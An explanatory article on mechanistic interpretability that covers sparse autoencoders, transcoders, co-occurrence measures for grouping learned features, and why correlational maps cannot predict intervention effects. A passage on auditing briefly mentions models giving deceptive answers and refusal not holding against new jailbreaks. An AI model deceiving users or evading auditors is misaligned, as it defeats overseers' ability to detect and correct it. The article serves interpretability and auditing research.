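# Correlational and interventional evidence for structure among learned features in neural networks

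## What are learned features, and what structure is claimed among them?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Since about 2023, much of the field has worked with *learned features*. To find them, a researcher trains a second network to break the first network's internal activity into thousands or millions of units, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as a country or a programming language. A list of a million features explains little by itself, so researchers have looked for structure among them and have described families of features, hierarchies, links from layer to layer, and circuits. Some of the evidence for this structure comes from recording which features are active together while the network runs undisturbed. The rest comes from changing a feature and measuring what happens, which answers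 a different question.

### Activations and neurons

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a long vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

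$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention term brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Its input is $h'_\ell$, the stream after the attention term is added. The *activations* are the values of all these vectors on a particular input.

Single neurons are mostly poor units of study because a typical neuron responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so concepts occupy overlapping directions in activation space and no neuron corresponds to just one of them. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, and the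 methods that the hypothesis inspired can find interpretable features even when superposition is absent.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The main tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It has two halves. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write them as

$$a(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

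The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model and computes a much longer vector $a$, with one entry per feature. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these entries to zero, and the few that remain are the sparse code. The decoder then rebuilds $x$ as a weighted sum of the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. For example, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses dictionaries of 16,384 features for each layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

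In its standard form, training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$. The first part penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises large or numerous activations. Some of $x$ always escapes. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, keep the leftover as an explicit error term,

$$x = \sum_i a_i d_i + b + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of the decoder and $b$ is its bias. In their SAEs for a 70-million-parameter model the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Whatever the model does with that remainder lies outside any explanation made of features.

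The SAE training objective has no term for how features relate to one another or for how a feature affects the model's output. *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that standard training imposes no hierarchy on features. An SAE describes activations compactly, but there is some reason to doubt that its units are also the units of the model's computation, because the dictionary is not unique. According to Barez and colleagues, retraining an SAE from a different random starting point often preserves fewer than half of its features, although broad groups of related features may be more stable.

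A *transcoder* is a variant of the SAE built for tracing computation. It uses a sparse code to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. The transcoder's features therefore stand in for the MLP's nonlinear step. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features and substituted them for a model's MLPs. With attention patterns and normalisation factors also held fixed, one feature's influence on another is linear on a given prompt and equals the source feature's activation times a weight. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of a varied set of prompts.

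### Activation, direction and label

"The China feature" can refer to the feature's activation, its decoder direction, or its label. The *activation* is a number, $a_i$, that varies from token to token and depends on the encoder. The *decoder direction* is a fixed vector, $d_i$, that the feature adds to the reconstruction whenever it fires. The *label* is a phrase that a person or a language model has written after looking at examples. It names a concept, which the feature may not match.

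*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a common method for labelling learned features. One language model reads the five texts that activate a feature most strongly, along with some that don't activate it, and writes a label. A second model then uses the label to predict whether the feature will activate on unseen texts. The predictions correlated well with actual activation, with medians of 0.65 to 0.71 for computer-science abstracts and 0.85 to 0.98 for astrophysics. This method tests only how well a label predicts activation, so it gives no information about what the feature does once it activates.

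*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on text about business competition and, when amplified, promotes talk of war. Either half of this description would mislead on its own, but together they suggest trade wars and bidding wars. Labels can also fail to capture the inputs a feature responds to. When Deng and colleagues extracted groups of features from prompts about Spain, no group contained a feature whose published label mentioned Spain.

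Some definitions of a feature avoid this problem by including a causal requirement. Barez and colleagues, for example, use the word only for structures whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. By that definition, an untested SAE unit is only a candidate feature. Researchers often use the word more loosely, counting every unit in the SAE's dictionary as a feature whether or not anyone has tested its effect.

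### Four ways to test a feature's effect

A prompt about capital cities illustrates how the standard techniques differ. Deng and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples, such as "The capital city of Peru is Lima", followed by "The capital city of China is", and the model assigned Beijing a probability of 97%. Suppose the dictionary has a feature that activates on the word "China".

*Ablation* means setting a feature's activation to zero, or to a reference value such as its average, and then running the rest of the computation. Deng and colleagues ablated a whole group of China features together. Beijing dropped out of the model's leading answers and was replaced by Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%). The model still named capitals, which suggests that the group represented the country and that the request for a capital was represented elsewhere.

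*Patching* replaces an activation with its value on a different input. A researcher would run the same prompt with "Nigeria" in place of "China", record the values of the two country features, and insert them into the China run. If the country features determine the answer, the output should shift towards Abuja. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. They gave the model a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressed the Texas features, and activated California features found on a matching prompt about Oakland. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

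*Steering* increases a feature's activation, and the new value need not match any real input. Arad and colleagues set the new activation to $a_i + s\,a_{\max}$, where $a_{\max}$ is the largest feature activation on the prompt and $s$ is a strength the researcher chooses. This adds $s\,a_{\max}\,d_i$ to the reconstructed vector. Deng and colleagues combined steering with ablation. When they set the China group to zero and amplified a Nigeria group, the model answered the question about China with "Abuja".

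*Attribution* estimates the result of an intervention without carrying it out. One first chooses a quantity $m$ to track, for instance $\log P(\text{Abuja}) - \log P(\text{Beijing})$. For a clean input and a patch input, Marks and colleagues define the true effect of patching an activation $a$ as

$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\mathrm{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\mathrm{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\mathrm{clean}}),$$

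where "do" signals that someone has forced the value. The simplest estimate multiplies the gradient by the size of the change:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\Big|_{a_{\mathrm{clean}}} (a_{\mathrm{patch}} - a_{\mathrm{clean}}).$$

Ablation sets $a_{\mathrm{patch}}$ to zero. Suppose the China feature has an activation of 8, and each extra unit raises the raw score for "Beijing" by 0.5. The estimated effect of ablation on that score is then $0.5 \times (0-8) = -4$. The method is fast because two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every feature in the model, but it approximates a curved relationship with a straight line. Marks and colleagues found the estimate accurate for most features but too low in the earliest layers, and used a slower method to correct it.

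### The structures

A *feature family* is a broad feature together with the narrower features that tend to fire with it. O'Neill and colleagues introduced the term after training SAEs on embeddings (vectors that summarise a text) of about 425,000 scientific abstracts. In their families, one frequently active feature fires alongside several rarer ones, which seldom fire with each other. Looser groupings of related features are usually called clusters.

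A stronger claim is that two features form a *parent-child hierarchy*, in which the child's concept is a special case of the parent's. Researchers have commonly tested this by activation coverage, the share of inputs activating the child that also activate the parent. *Tree SAE* argues that high coverage is necessary for a real parent but not sufficient, since a feature that fires very often will cover many others whatever it represents. In practice, though, even a real parent can have low coverage because of absorption, in which a general feature does not fire on inputs where a more specific one has taken over its role.

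*Dependence between successive layers* is the claim that a feature in one layer fires because of particular features in the layer before. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, looked for possible examples in GPT-2 small. In what looks like a logical AND, a layer-2 feature that responds to mentions of Estonia almost never fires unless two layer-1 features also fire, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones.

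A *module* is a set of features that supposedly works as a unit. For example, Deng and colleagues assembled a China group and a capital-city group by linking features in adjacent layers whose activations rose and fell together over a prompt. A *circuit* is a more specific structure, a directed graph whose nodes are features and whose arrows are influences, and which supposedly carries out a computation, such as getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

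Each of these claims implies something about how features fire when the network runs undisturbed, and something about what happens when researchers intervene on them. The methods used to find the structure usually make the implications for firing explicit. Readers infer the implications for interventions from words like "parent" and "module".

| Structure | What it predicts about firing | What it predicts about interventions |
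|---|---|---|
| Family or cluster | Members fire on the same inputs more often than chance would produce. | Steering any member moves the output towards the same broad subject. |
| Parent-child hierarchy | The parent is active wherever the child is, but not the reverse. | Ablating the parent removes the general property, while ablating the child removes only the detail. |
| Dependence between layers | The later feature fires when the earlier one has fired. | Ablating the earlier feature weakens or silences the later one. |
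| Module or circuit | The features are active together when the model performs the function. | Ablating the set disrupts that function and spares others; in a circuit, changing a node also changes the nodes its arrows point to. |

### Seeing a feature at zero and setting it to zero

The middle column of the table does not imply the right-hand one. Take a feature A and a feature B in a later layer, and compare

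$$P(B \text{ active} \mid A \text{ active}) \quad\text{with}\quad P(B \text{ active} \mid \mathrm{do}(A = 0)).$$

The probability on the left is observational. To estimate it, one runs the model on a body of text and counts how often B fired on the tokens where A fired. The probability on the right is interventional, and requires running the model again with A forced to zero. The comparison is informative only on inputs where A would otherwise have fired, since forcing A to zero changes nothing when it is already zero. The causal test in Balcells and colleagues takes inputs on which both features fire, sets the earlier feature to zero, holds everything else constant, and measures the average change in the later one. They say that none of their similarity measures can establish whether one feature causally affects another.

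Suppose feature B is active on 95% of the tokens where feature A is active. If we set A to zero on those same tokens, B's rate might fall to 5%, or it might stay at 94% because some earlier feature drives both. The 95% figure is compatible with either result. Measuring how often B is active on tokens where A is already inactive doesn't help either, because those tokens come from texts about other things, where B may be inactive for reasons unrelated to A.

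Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) place this distinction on Judea Pearl's causal ladder in *Position*, which argues for stating interpretability claims in causal terms. The first rung concerns association (whether A correlates with B), the second concerns intervention (whether changing A changes B), and the third concerns what would have happened in a particular case under different conditions. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. The paper classifies SAE features and automatically written labels as associational evidence and circuit ablation as interventional evidence, and it finds that researchers regularly describe associational evidence in interventional terms.

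The difference between correlational and interventional evidence matters to an auditor, someone who examines a model for hidden or dangerous behaviour. A feature that reliably accompanies the behaviour may be enough to raise an alarm, provided that the text in deployment resembles the text in the tests. But co-occurrence cannot establish why the model behaves as it does, or certify that disabling part of the model will stop the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusing harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, one can detect refusal from that layer, but the layer may not produce it. Even a successful intervention supports a claim only about the conditions tested, not about new kinds of jailbreak.

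Correlational maps remain attractive because they take little computation. The feature graph for GPT-2 small has about 300,000 nodes and more than six billion possible links between adjacent layers, far too many to ablate one at a time. But if an auditor disables a group of features that correlate with deceptive answers without causing them, the deception will continue. An auditor who searches feature labels for alarming words could also miss a feature that activates on business news but makes the model more likely to talk about war.

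## How is structure inferred from features that fire together?

To build a co-occurrence map, a researcher runs the network on a large body of text, marks each feature as on or off for every piece of text, and counts how often each pair of features is on together. A formula converts each pair's counts into a score, a threshold removes the weak scores, and a clustering algorithm uses the remaining links to sort the features into groups. Every step involves a choice, and different choices can produce different groups from the same network.

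Studies define "together" differently. O'Neill and colleagues counted two features as co-occurring if both were active on the same abstract, whereas *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) used blocks of 256 tokens. A feature for opening brackets and a feature for closing brackets would rarely fire on the same token, but both would fire in almost every block of computer code. Co-occurrence within a block or document therefore tends to reflect subject matter, while co-occurrence on a token reflects wording and grammar.

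### Measures of co-occurrence

Suppose that in 1,000,000 tokens feature A fires on 10,000, feature B fires on 1,000, and both fire on 900. The simplest score is the conditional frequency, which depends on the direction in which one reads it:

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{n_{AB}}{n_B}=\frac{900}{1{,}000}=0.9 \qquad P(B\mid A)=\frac{n_{AB}}{n_A}=\frac{900}{10{,}000}=0.09$$

If A is a candidate parent of B, $P(A\mid B)$ is the activation coverage. When the two features are in successive layers, researchers call $P(A\mid B)$ and $P(B\mid A)$ necessity and sufficiency.

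*Jaccard similarity* divides the shared tokens by all the tokens on which at least one of the features fires:

$$J=\frac{n_{AB}}{n_A+n_B-n_{AB}}=\frac{900}{10{,}100}\approx 0.09$$

Since B fires a tenth as often as A, this score could not exceed 0.1 even if A covered B completely.

The *phi coefficient* also takes account of the tokens on which neither feature fires. Write $n_{11}$ for the tokens with both features (900), $n_{10}$ for A alone (9,100), $n_{01}$ for B alone (100) and $n_{00}$ for neither (989,900). Then

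$$\phi=\frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_A(N-n_A)\,n_B(N-n_B)}}\approx 0.28$$

With these firing rates phi can't rise above 0.31, so a value that looks weak is close to its ceiling.

*Pearson correlation* is the more general formula

$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(b_t-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (b_t-\bar b)^2}}$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two features' values on token $t$. If those values are just 1 for on and 0 for off, $r$ equals phi. If they are activation strengths, a handful of tokens with very strong activations can dominate the result.

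Finally, *lift* compares the observed overlap with the overlap expected of two unrelated features, and *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) is its logarithm:

$$\text{lift}=\frac{P(A,B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}=\frac{0.0009}{0.01\times 0.001}=90 \qquad \text{PMI}=\log_2 90\approx 6.5 \text{ bits}$$

Two more pairs show how much the result depends on the measure. Features C and D each fire on 10,000 tokens and fire together on 3,000. Feature E fires on half of all tokens, including 900 of the 1,000 on which B fires.

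| Measure | A and B | C and D | E and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger conditional frequency | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Jaccard | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| Phi | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Lift | 90 | 30 | 1.8 |

A conditional frequency threshold of 0.5 gives B two possible parents, A and E, and leaves C and D unrelated. A Jaccard threshold of 0.1 leaves only the link between C and D. Lift ranks the pair A and B well above the pair C and D, while phi hardly separates the two pairs. None of these results is an error. Conditional frequency suits a search for hierarchy because it tolerates a large difference in how often the two features fire, while Jaccard suits a search for near-duplicate features.

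Some measures are poor choices for sparse features. Li and colleagues also tried the simple matching coefficient, which is the share of cases where two features are both on or both off. A and B score 0.991 on this measure, lower than the 0.998 for two features that fire on 1,000 tokens each and never overlap.

### The feature-family algorithm

O'Neill and colleagues designed their algorithm in 2024 to find hierarchies, and they built it on conditional frequency. It runs as follows:

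1. Keep only features whose labels predict their activation well, with a score of at least 0.8 on two measures of accuracy.
2. Count the abstracts on which features $i$ and $j$ both fire, $C_{ij}$, and divide by the number on which $i$ fires: $C^{\text{norm}}_{ij}=C_{ij}/(f_i+\epsilon)$. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.
3. Discard values below 0.1. For A and B above, the 0.9 survives and the 0.09 does not.
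4. Build a maximum spanning tree, the loop-free set of links with the greatest total weight. Where three features all have links to one another, the weakest of the three links goes.
5. Point every link from the more frequent feature to the rarer one.
6. Start at each feature that has no incoming arrow and follow the arrows down every branch until they run out, a procedure called depth-first search. The features reached in this way form a family.
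7. Remove the parents, rebuild the tree and search again, for three rounds in all. This recovers finer families and overlaps that a single tree hides.
8. Remove duplicates, meaning families whose shared members make up more than 60% of their combined membership.

If the families are real, the table of co-occurrences should show blocks once its rows and columns are sorted by family. The blocks should also be sparse inside, since children seldom fire with each other. O'Neill and colleagues measured both properties in three sizes of dictionary for each field:

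| Abstracts and dictionary size | Parent–child co-occurrence relative to child–child | Co-occurrence within families relative to between | The same, weighted by activation strength | Features in a family with a reliable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics, 3,072 | 11.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 36% |
| Astrophysics, 6,144 | 11.8 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 31% |
| Astrophysics, 9,216 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 24% |
| Computer science, 3,072 | 2.4 | 8.4 | 0.9 | 23% |
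| Computer science, 6,144 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 1.1 | 30% |
| Computer science, 9,216 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 41% |

The astrophysics families look like broad topics with separate subtopics. The computer-science families fit this pattern much less convincingly, because in the largest dictionary child features fired with each other almost as often as with their parent. In both fields, the blocks were faintest in the largest dictionary. The algorithm grouped features into families because they co-occurred, so some contrast between blocks and background is automatic.

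An arrow's direction shows which feature fires more often, not which one influences the other. A points to B because A fires on 10,000 tokens and B on 1,000. A feature for galaxies would probably fire more often than one for neural networks in astrophysics abstracts and less often in computer-science abstracts, so changing the corpus could reverse an arrow between them even if the dictionary stayed the same. The parent also could not influence the child's activation here, because the encoder computes all features in the dictionary at once from the same vector.

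O'Neill and colleagues intervened on feature families in a search engine, not inside a language model. They took 50 real literature queries for each field, changed feature activations in the query's embedding, and retrieved the ten closest papers before and after. A language model then compared the two lists and guessed, from five options, which feature had been turned up or down. As a baseline, a language model rewrote the query in words. Changing single features led to more accurate guesses than rewriting did, by about 20% when the altered query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original. For whole families, only turning the family down beat rewriting. They suggest that turning down every member removes a subject thoroughly, while a search for a general subject doesn't need all its subtopics turned up. The result is evidence that a family's label describes the combined effect of its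 members, but it doesn't test the hierarchy, because they changed parent and children by the same amount.

More recent work often groups features without arranging them in a tree. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) scores each pair of features by their mutual information divided by $\sqrt{H_g H_h}$, where $H_g$ and $H_h$ are the entropies of the two features. Mutual information averages the PMI over all four combinations of on and off. The paper keeps the top 1% of pairs as links and runs the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups with unusually many links inside them. This produced 814 clusters of at least four features. Because the cutoff is a percentage, the method will always find links, even if the strongest ones are weak.

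A fixed threshold can also merge most features into a single cluster. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) links two features of a driving model when their phi coefficient across 106,360 scenes exceeds a chosen threshold, and treats every connected set of three or more features as a cluster. With the threshold at 0.20, 238 of the 258 features fell into one cluster. A single link is enough to merge two groups under this rule, so a small change in the threshold can erase most of the structure.

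### Lobes

In work first released in 2024, Li and colleagues looked for larger groups of features. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B, recorded which of about 16,000 features in layer 12 fired in each block of 256 tokens, and clustered the features by co-occurrence. They called the clusters "lobes", by analogy with the brain. When they asked for two lobes, one was active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. When they asked for three, the prose lobe split roughly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. They found the code and mathematics lobe with all five co-occurrence measures they tried.

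They then asked whether features in the same lobe also have similar decoder directions. Their null hypothesis was that features which fire together are scattered evenly through activation space. They clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their directions, and the agreement between the two sets of clusters was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and it beat a classifier given random directions by 74 standard deviations. The phi coefficient gave the best match between co-occurrence and geometry.

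These figures rule out random geometry. They are so large partly because there are so many features. Shuffled labels for 16,000 features almost never agree by more than a tiny amount, so even modest agreement is far more than chance would produce. The paper calls the lobes "functional" only in the sense that their features tend to fire in the same documents. Li and colleagues did not ablate or steer a lobe, and the type of document is enough to explain why features for brackets, variable names and equations appear together.

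### Conditional-dependence graphs

Suppose two features, X and Y, fire only in Python code. Python makes up 1% of the tokens, and within it each feature fires on half the tokens, independently of the other. Over the whole corpus their lift is 100 and their phi is about 0.5. Within Python their lift is 1, so seeing one gives no information about the other. A map based on any of the measures above would still link X and Y strongly.

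Statisticians deal with this problem by measuring the dependence between two variables after accounting for all the others. *Topology Identification and Inference over Graphs* (2025) gives the standard construction, which links two variables when their partial correlation is not zero:

$$\rho_{ij\mid\text{rest}}=-\frac{\Omega_{ij}}{\sqrt{\Omega_{ii}\,\Omega_{jj}}}$$

Here $\Omega$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. If the variables follow a joint Gaussian distribution, a missing link means that the two are independent given the rest. Feature activations are far from Gaussian, since most are zero and none is negative. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, therefore record each feature as $s_i=+1$ (on) or $-1$ (off) and fit an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets:

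$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is zero exactly when features $i$ and $j$ are independent given all the others. In practice, one fits the model by predicting each feature from the rest, much like fitting a set of logistic regressions.

Bhalla and colleagues look for groups of features that jointly represent a continuous concept, such as temperature or the day of the week. The activations for such a concept often lie along a curve or surface, which they call a manifold. Sometimes each feature covers only a small stretch of it. Features for Monday and Thursday then belong to the same group but almost never fire together, and their coupling is strongly negative. A search for features that fire together would miss the group, so Bhalla and colleagues cluster by the size of the coupling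 and ignore its sign.

The paper compared five measures on nine features from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional frequency separated the three groups most clearly, while Pearson correlation of activation strengths and cosine similarity of decoder directions failed to separate them. The test was small, and the success of plain conditional frequency suggests that the more complex Ising method was not essential for it. On a full dictionary of 32,768 features, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurement. The paper still describes such grouping after the fact as "a workaround, not a solution", because many features respond to a mixture of things, which blurs the couplings.

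The conditional graph can remove the link between X and Y only if some feature in the dictionary represents Python. If the SAE never learned one, or if that information is in the SAE's reconstruction error, the false link remains. The couplings also have no direction. Bhalla and colleagues ran an intervention in which the model's answers changed smoothly as they moved its activations along a path from, say, cold to hot. But they found that path using labelled prompts about temperature, so the experiment is evidence that the manifold is real but doesn't test the discovered groups of features.

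### Composition, ambiguity and faulty features

Clarke's *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* describes two reasons why a pair of features might fire together more often than chance and shared topics can explain. Both come from work on GPT-2 small that Clarke published in December 2024. The features may act *compositionally*, with each supplying part of a description. In one cluster, several features together appear to represent a token's position within a web address. Alternatively, the pair may reflect *ambiguity*, when the text so far supports more than one reading. For example, a feature for rivers and a feature for finance might both fire weakly on the word "bank" until later words make the meaning clear.

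Either pattern can be mistaken for a family. Suppose one feature marks tokens that begin with a space, and seven others mark the days of the week. The space feature fires often and fires with every day feature, but the day features don't fire with each other. O'Neill and colleagues' algorithm would make "begins with a space" the parent of "Monday". Clarke also found that clusters became smaller and rarer as the dictionary grew, and concluded that they occur mainly in small SAEs with coarse features. The structure in a co-occurrence map therefore depends partly on the dictionary.

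*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many of the features that were active before. This conflicts with the simple sense of *composition*, in which active features are a list of properties and the adjective should add features while leaving the noun's in place. Texts with overlapping sets of features tend to be related in meaning, but the overlap matches human categories no better than the model's raw activations do.

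The SAE can also create co-occurrence that has no counterpart in the model. This is clearest in toy experiments where the researcher knows the true concepts. In *Broken Latents*, chanind and Till (2024) trained an SAE with only five features, whose encoder and decoder shared weights, on data made from twenty concepts. When the concepts were independent, the SAE recovered five of them exactly. Then they made concept 12 appear whenever concept 5 or 7 did. The features for 5 and 7 each absorbed a piece of concept 12, and each fired weakly when concept 12 appeared alone. A co-occurrence count would link the two features on those inputs, although neither concept 5 nor 7 was present.

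In another experiment, chanind and Till gave a standard SAE eight features for four independent concepts. The SAE used one of the spare features for the combination of two concepts, and the features for the separate concepts did not fire when both were present. Counting how often those two features fire together would suggest that the concepts exclude each other, even though they are independent. Their proposed training change fixed several of the toy cases, but they struggled to make it work on SAEs for real language models.

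*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) followed this up and linked the problem to a setting that every SAE has, the number of features allowed to be active at once. If that number is too low, the SAE reconstructs its input better by blending correlated concepts than by separating them. An SAE that blends concepts which appear together will give their features similar decoder directions, and the match between co-occurrence and geometry in the lobes would then be partly a product of training.

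### Chance links

Co-occurrence scores are least reliable for rare features. Take two unrelated features that each fire on 100 tokens in a million. The expected number of shared tokens is

$$10^6\times10^{-4}\times10^{-4}=0.01$$

so there is about a 1% chance that they share at least one. If they share exactly one, their lift is 100. That is higher than the lift of 90 for A and B, which rested on 900 shared tokens.

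A 1% chance matters little for one pair, but it adds up over the six billion possible links in the GPT-2 small graph. If every feature were this rare and none were related, the number of false links would depend on how many shared tokens the researcher required:

| Minimum shared tokens | Chance for one unrelated pair | Expected false links among 6 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 60 million |
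| 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 6 million | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 2.4 billion | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1 in 1.2 trillion | 0.005 |

The usual significance thresholds are too loose at this scale. A cut-off of $p<0.001$ would admit six million false links. To keep the chance of even one false link below 5%, each test would need a cut-off of about $8\times10^{-12}$.

Requiring five shared tokens is less safe than it looks, because the calculation treats tokens as independent draws and text is repetitive. One long document about both subjects could supply all five. It is safer to require overlap in several separate documents, and to compare the result with a baseline made by shuffling each feature's activations among documents.

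Very frequent features cause the opposite problem, as with feature E, which covered 90% of B while barely exceeding chance. Many researchers avoid both problems by discarding the rarest and most frequent features, but this can lose useful information. The driving study dropped 125 of its 384 features because each fired on fewer than 0.5% of scenes (about 530), but those scenes could well include the unusual situations that matter most for safety. Frequent features can be informative too. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that when researchers removed the part of the activations that these features occupy and retrained the SAE, almost no frequent features reappeared, so they reflect something in the model. Some of them track position in the text.

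A shuffled comparison rules out chance links, but a group of features that passes it may still not represent what the researcher supposes. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for clusters in which the model represents a blend of several possibilities. Features that merely cover neighbouring regions of activation space can produce the same geometric shape. The paper therefore checks whether position within the shape predicts more than the best single feature does, and runs the same check on three null clusters. It also reports steering results, which it describes as suggestive but not definitive.

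The clearest example of a statistically significant group that failed an intervention comes from attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) clustered heads with the Ising method and then ablated the clusters. In two ordinary language models, this did more damage than ablating random sets of heads of the same size. The third model was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. Xu sorted its inputs by the route they took and found clusters that matched known types of head 3.05 standard deviations better than clusters from randomly sorted inputs, but ablating the chosen cluster improved the model's predictions. Heads can cluster because they all add a similar signal that the rest of the network compensates for, and clustering alone can't distinguish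 such a group from a working circuit.

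## Why does co-occurrence not settle what an intervention will do?

Take a network small enough to work out by hand. An early signal S has the value 0, 1 or 2, depending on the input. Two later features, A and B, reflect that signal, and the output Y is three times B. Two different wirings fit this description:

$$\text{Fork:}\quad A=S,\quad B=2S,\quad Y=3B$$

$$\text{Chain:}\quad A=S,\quad B=2A,\quad Y=3B$$

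In the fork, S drives A and B separately, and nothing depends on A. In the chain, S affects B only through A.

| S | A | B | Output | Output after ablating A in the fork | Output after ablating A in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The first four columns are the same for both networks, so every co-occurrence score, correlation or cluster computed from them is the same too. A larger sample of text would only repeat the same three rows. But ablating A reduces the chain's output to zero and does not change the fork's.

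The fork and the chain belong to a larger family of networks in which $B=wA+(2-w)S$. Since A equals S on every natural input, B equals 2S on those inputs for any $w$. Ablating A changes the output by $-3wA$, so the output stays the same when $w=0$ (the fork), falls to zero when $w=2$ (the chain), and grows when $w=-1$. The natural activations are therefore compatible with an effect of any size in either direction. This kind of redundancy is plausible in a transformer, because the residual stream carries early signals forward and a late layer can use S directly even when A also represents it.

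### Common causes and observational equivalence

In the fork, S is a common cause of A and B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* gives the example of two geysers a mile apart that usually erupt at almost the same time. They probably share an underground source, in which case plugging one need not stop the other. In the entry's version of Hans Reichenbach's principle, two correlated events that don't cause each other have a common cause, and they become independent once that cause is held fixed. Philosophers disagree about when the principle is valid, but it suggests checking whether A and B still vary together among inputs with the same S. This check doesn't help in the toy network, because neither feature varies when S is fixed.

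Two causal models are *observationally equivalent* if they produce the same distribution of observations. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, worked out when this happens for models drawn as graphs of arrows. The chains $X\to Y\to Z$ and $X\leftarrow Y\leftarrow Z$ and the fork $X\leftarrow Y\to Z$ are equivalent because in each, X and Z are independent given Y. The collider $X\to Y\leftarrow Z$ is not equivalent to them, because its X and Z are independent until Y is known. In general, two graphs are equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders between unlinked variables. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) points out that even infinite observational data can't single out one model from a set of equivalent ones, although these models imply different effects of interventions.

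The toy networks are a slightly different case because the fork links S with B, while the chain links A with B. They match because A is an exact copy of S. If the copy were imperfect, someone who had recorded S could take inputs with the same S and check whether B followed A's random errors. If nobody has recorded S, a match doesn't require exact copying. Lee and Spekkens (2015) showed in *Causal inference via algebraic geometry* that, for pairs of on-off variables, any model in which one influences the other has an equivalent model with only a hidden common cause.

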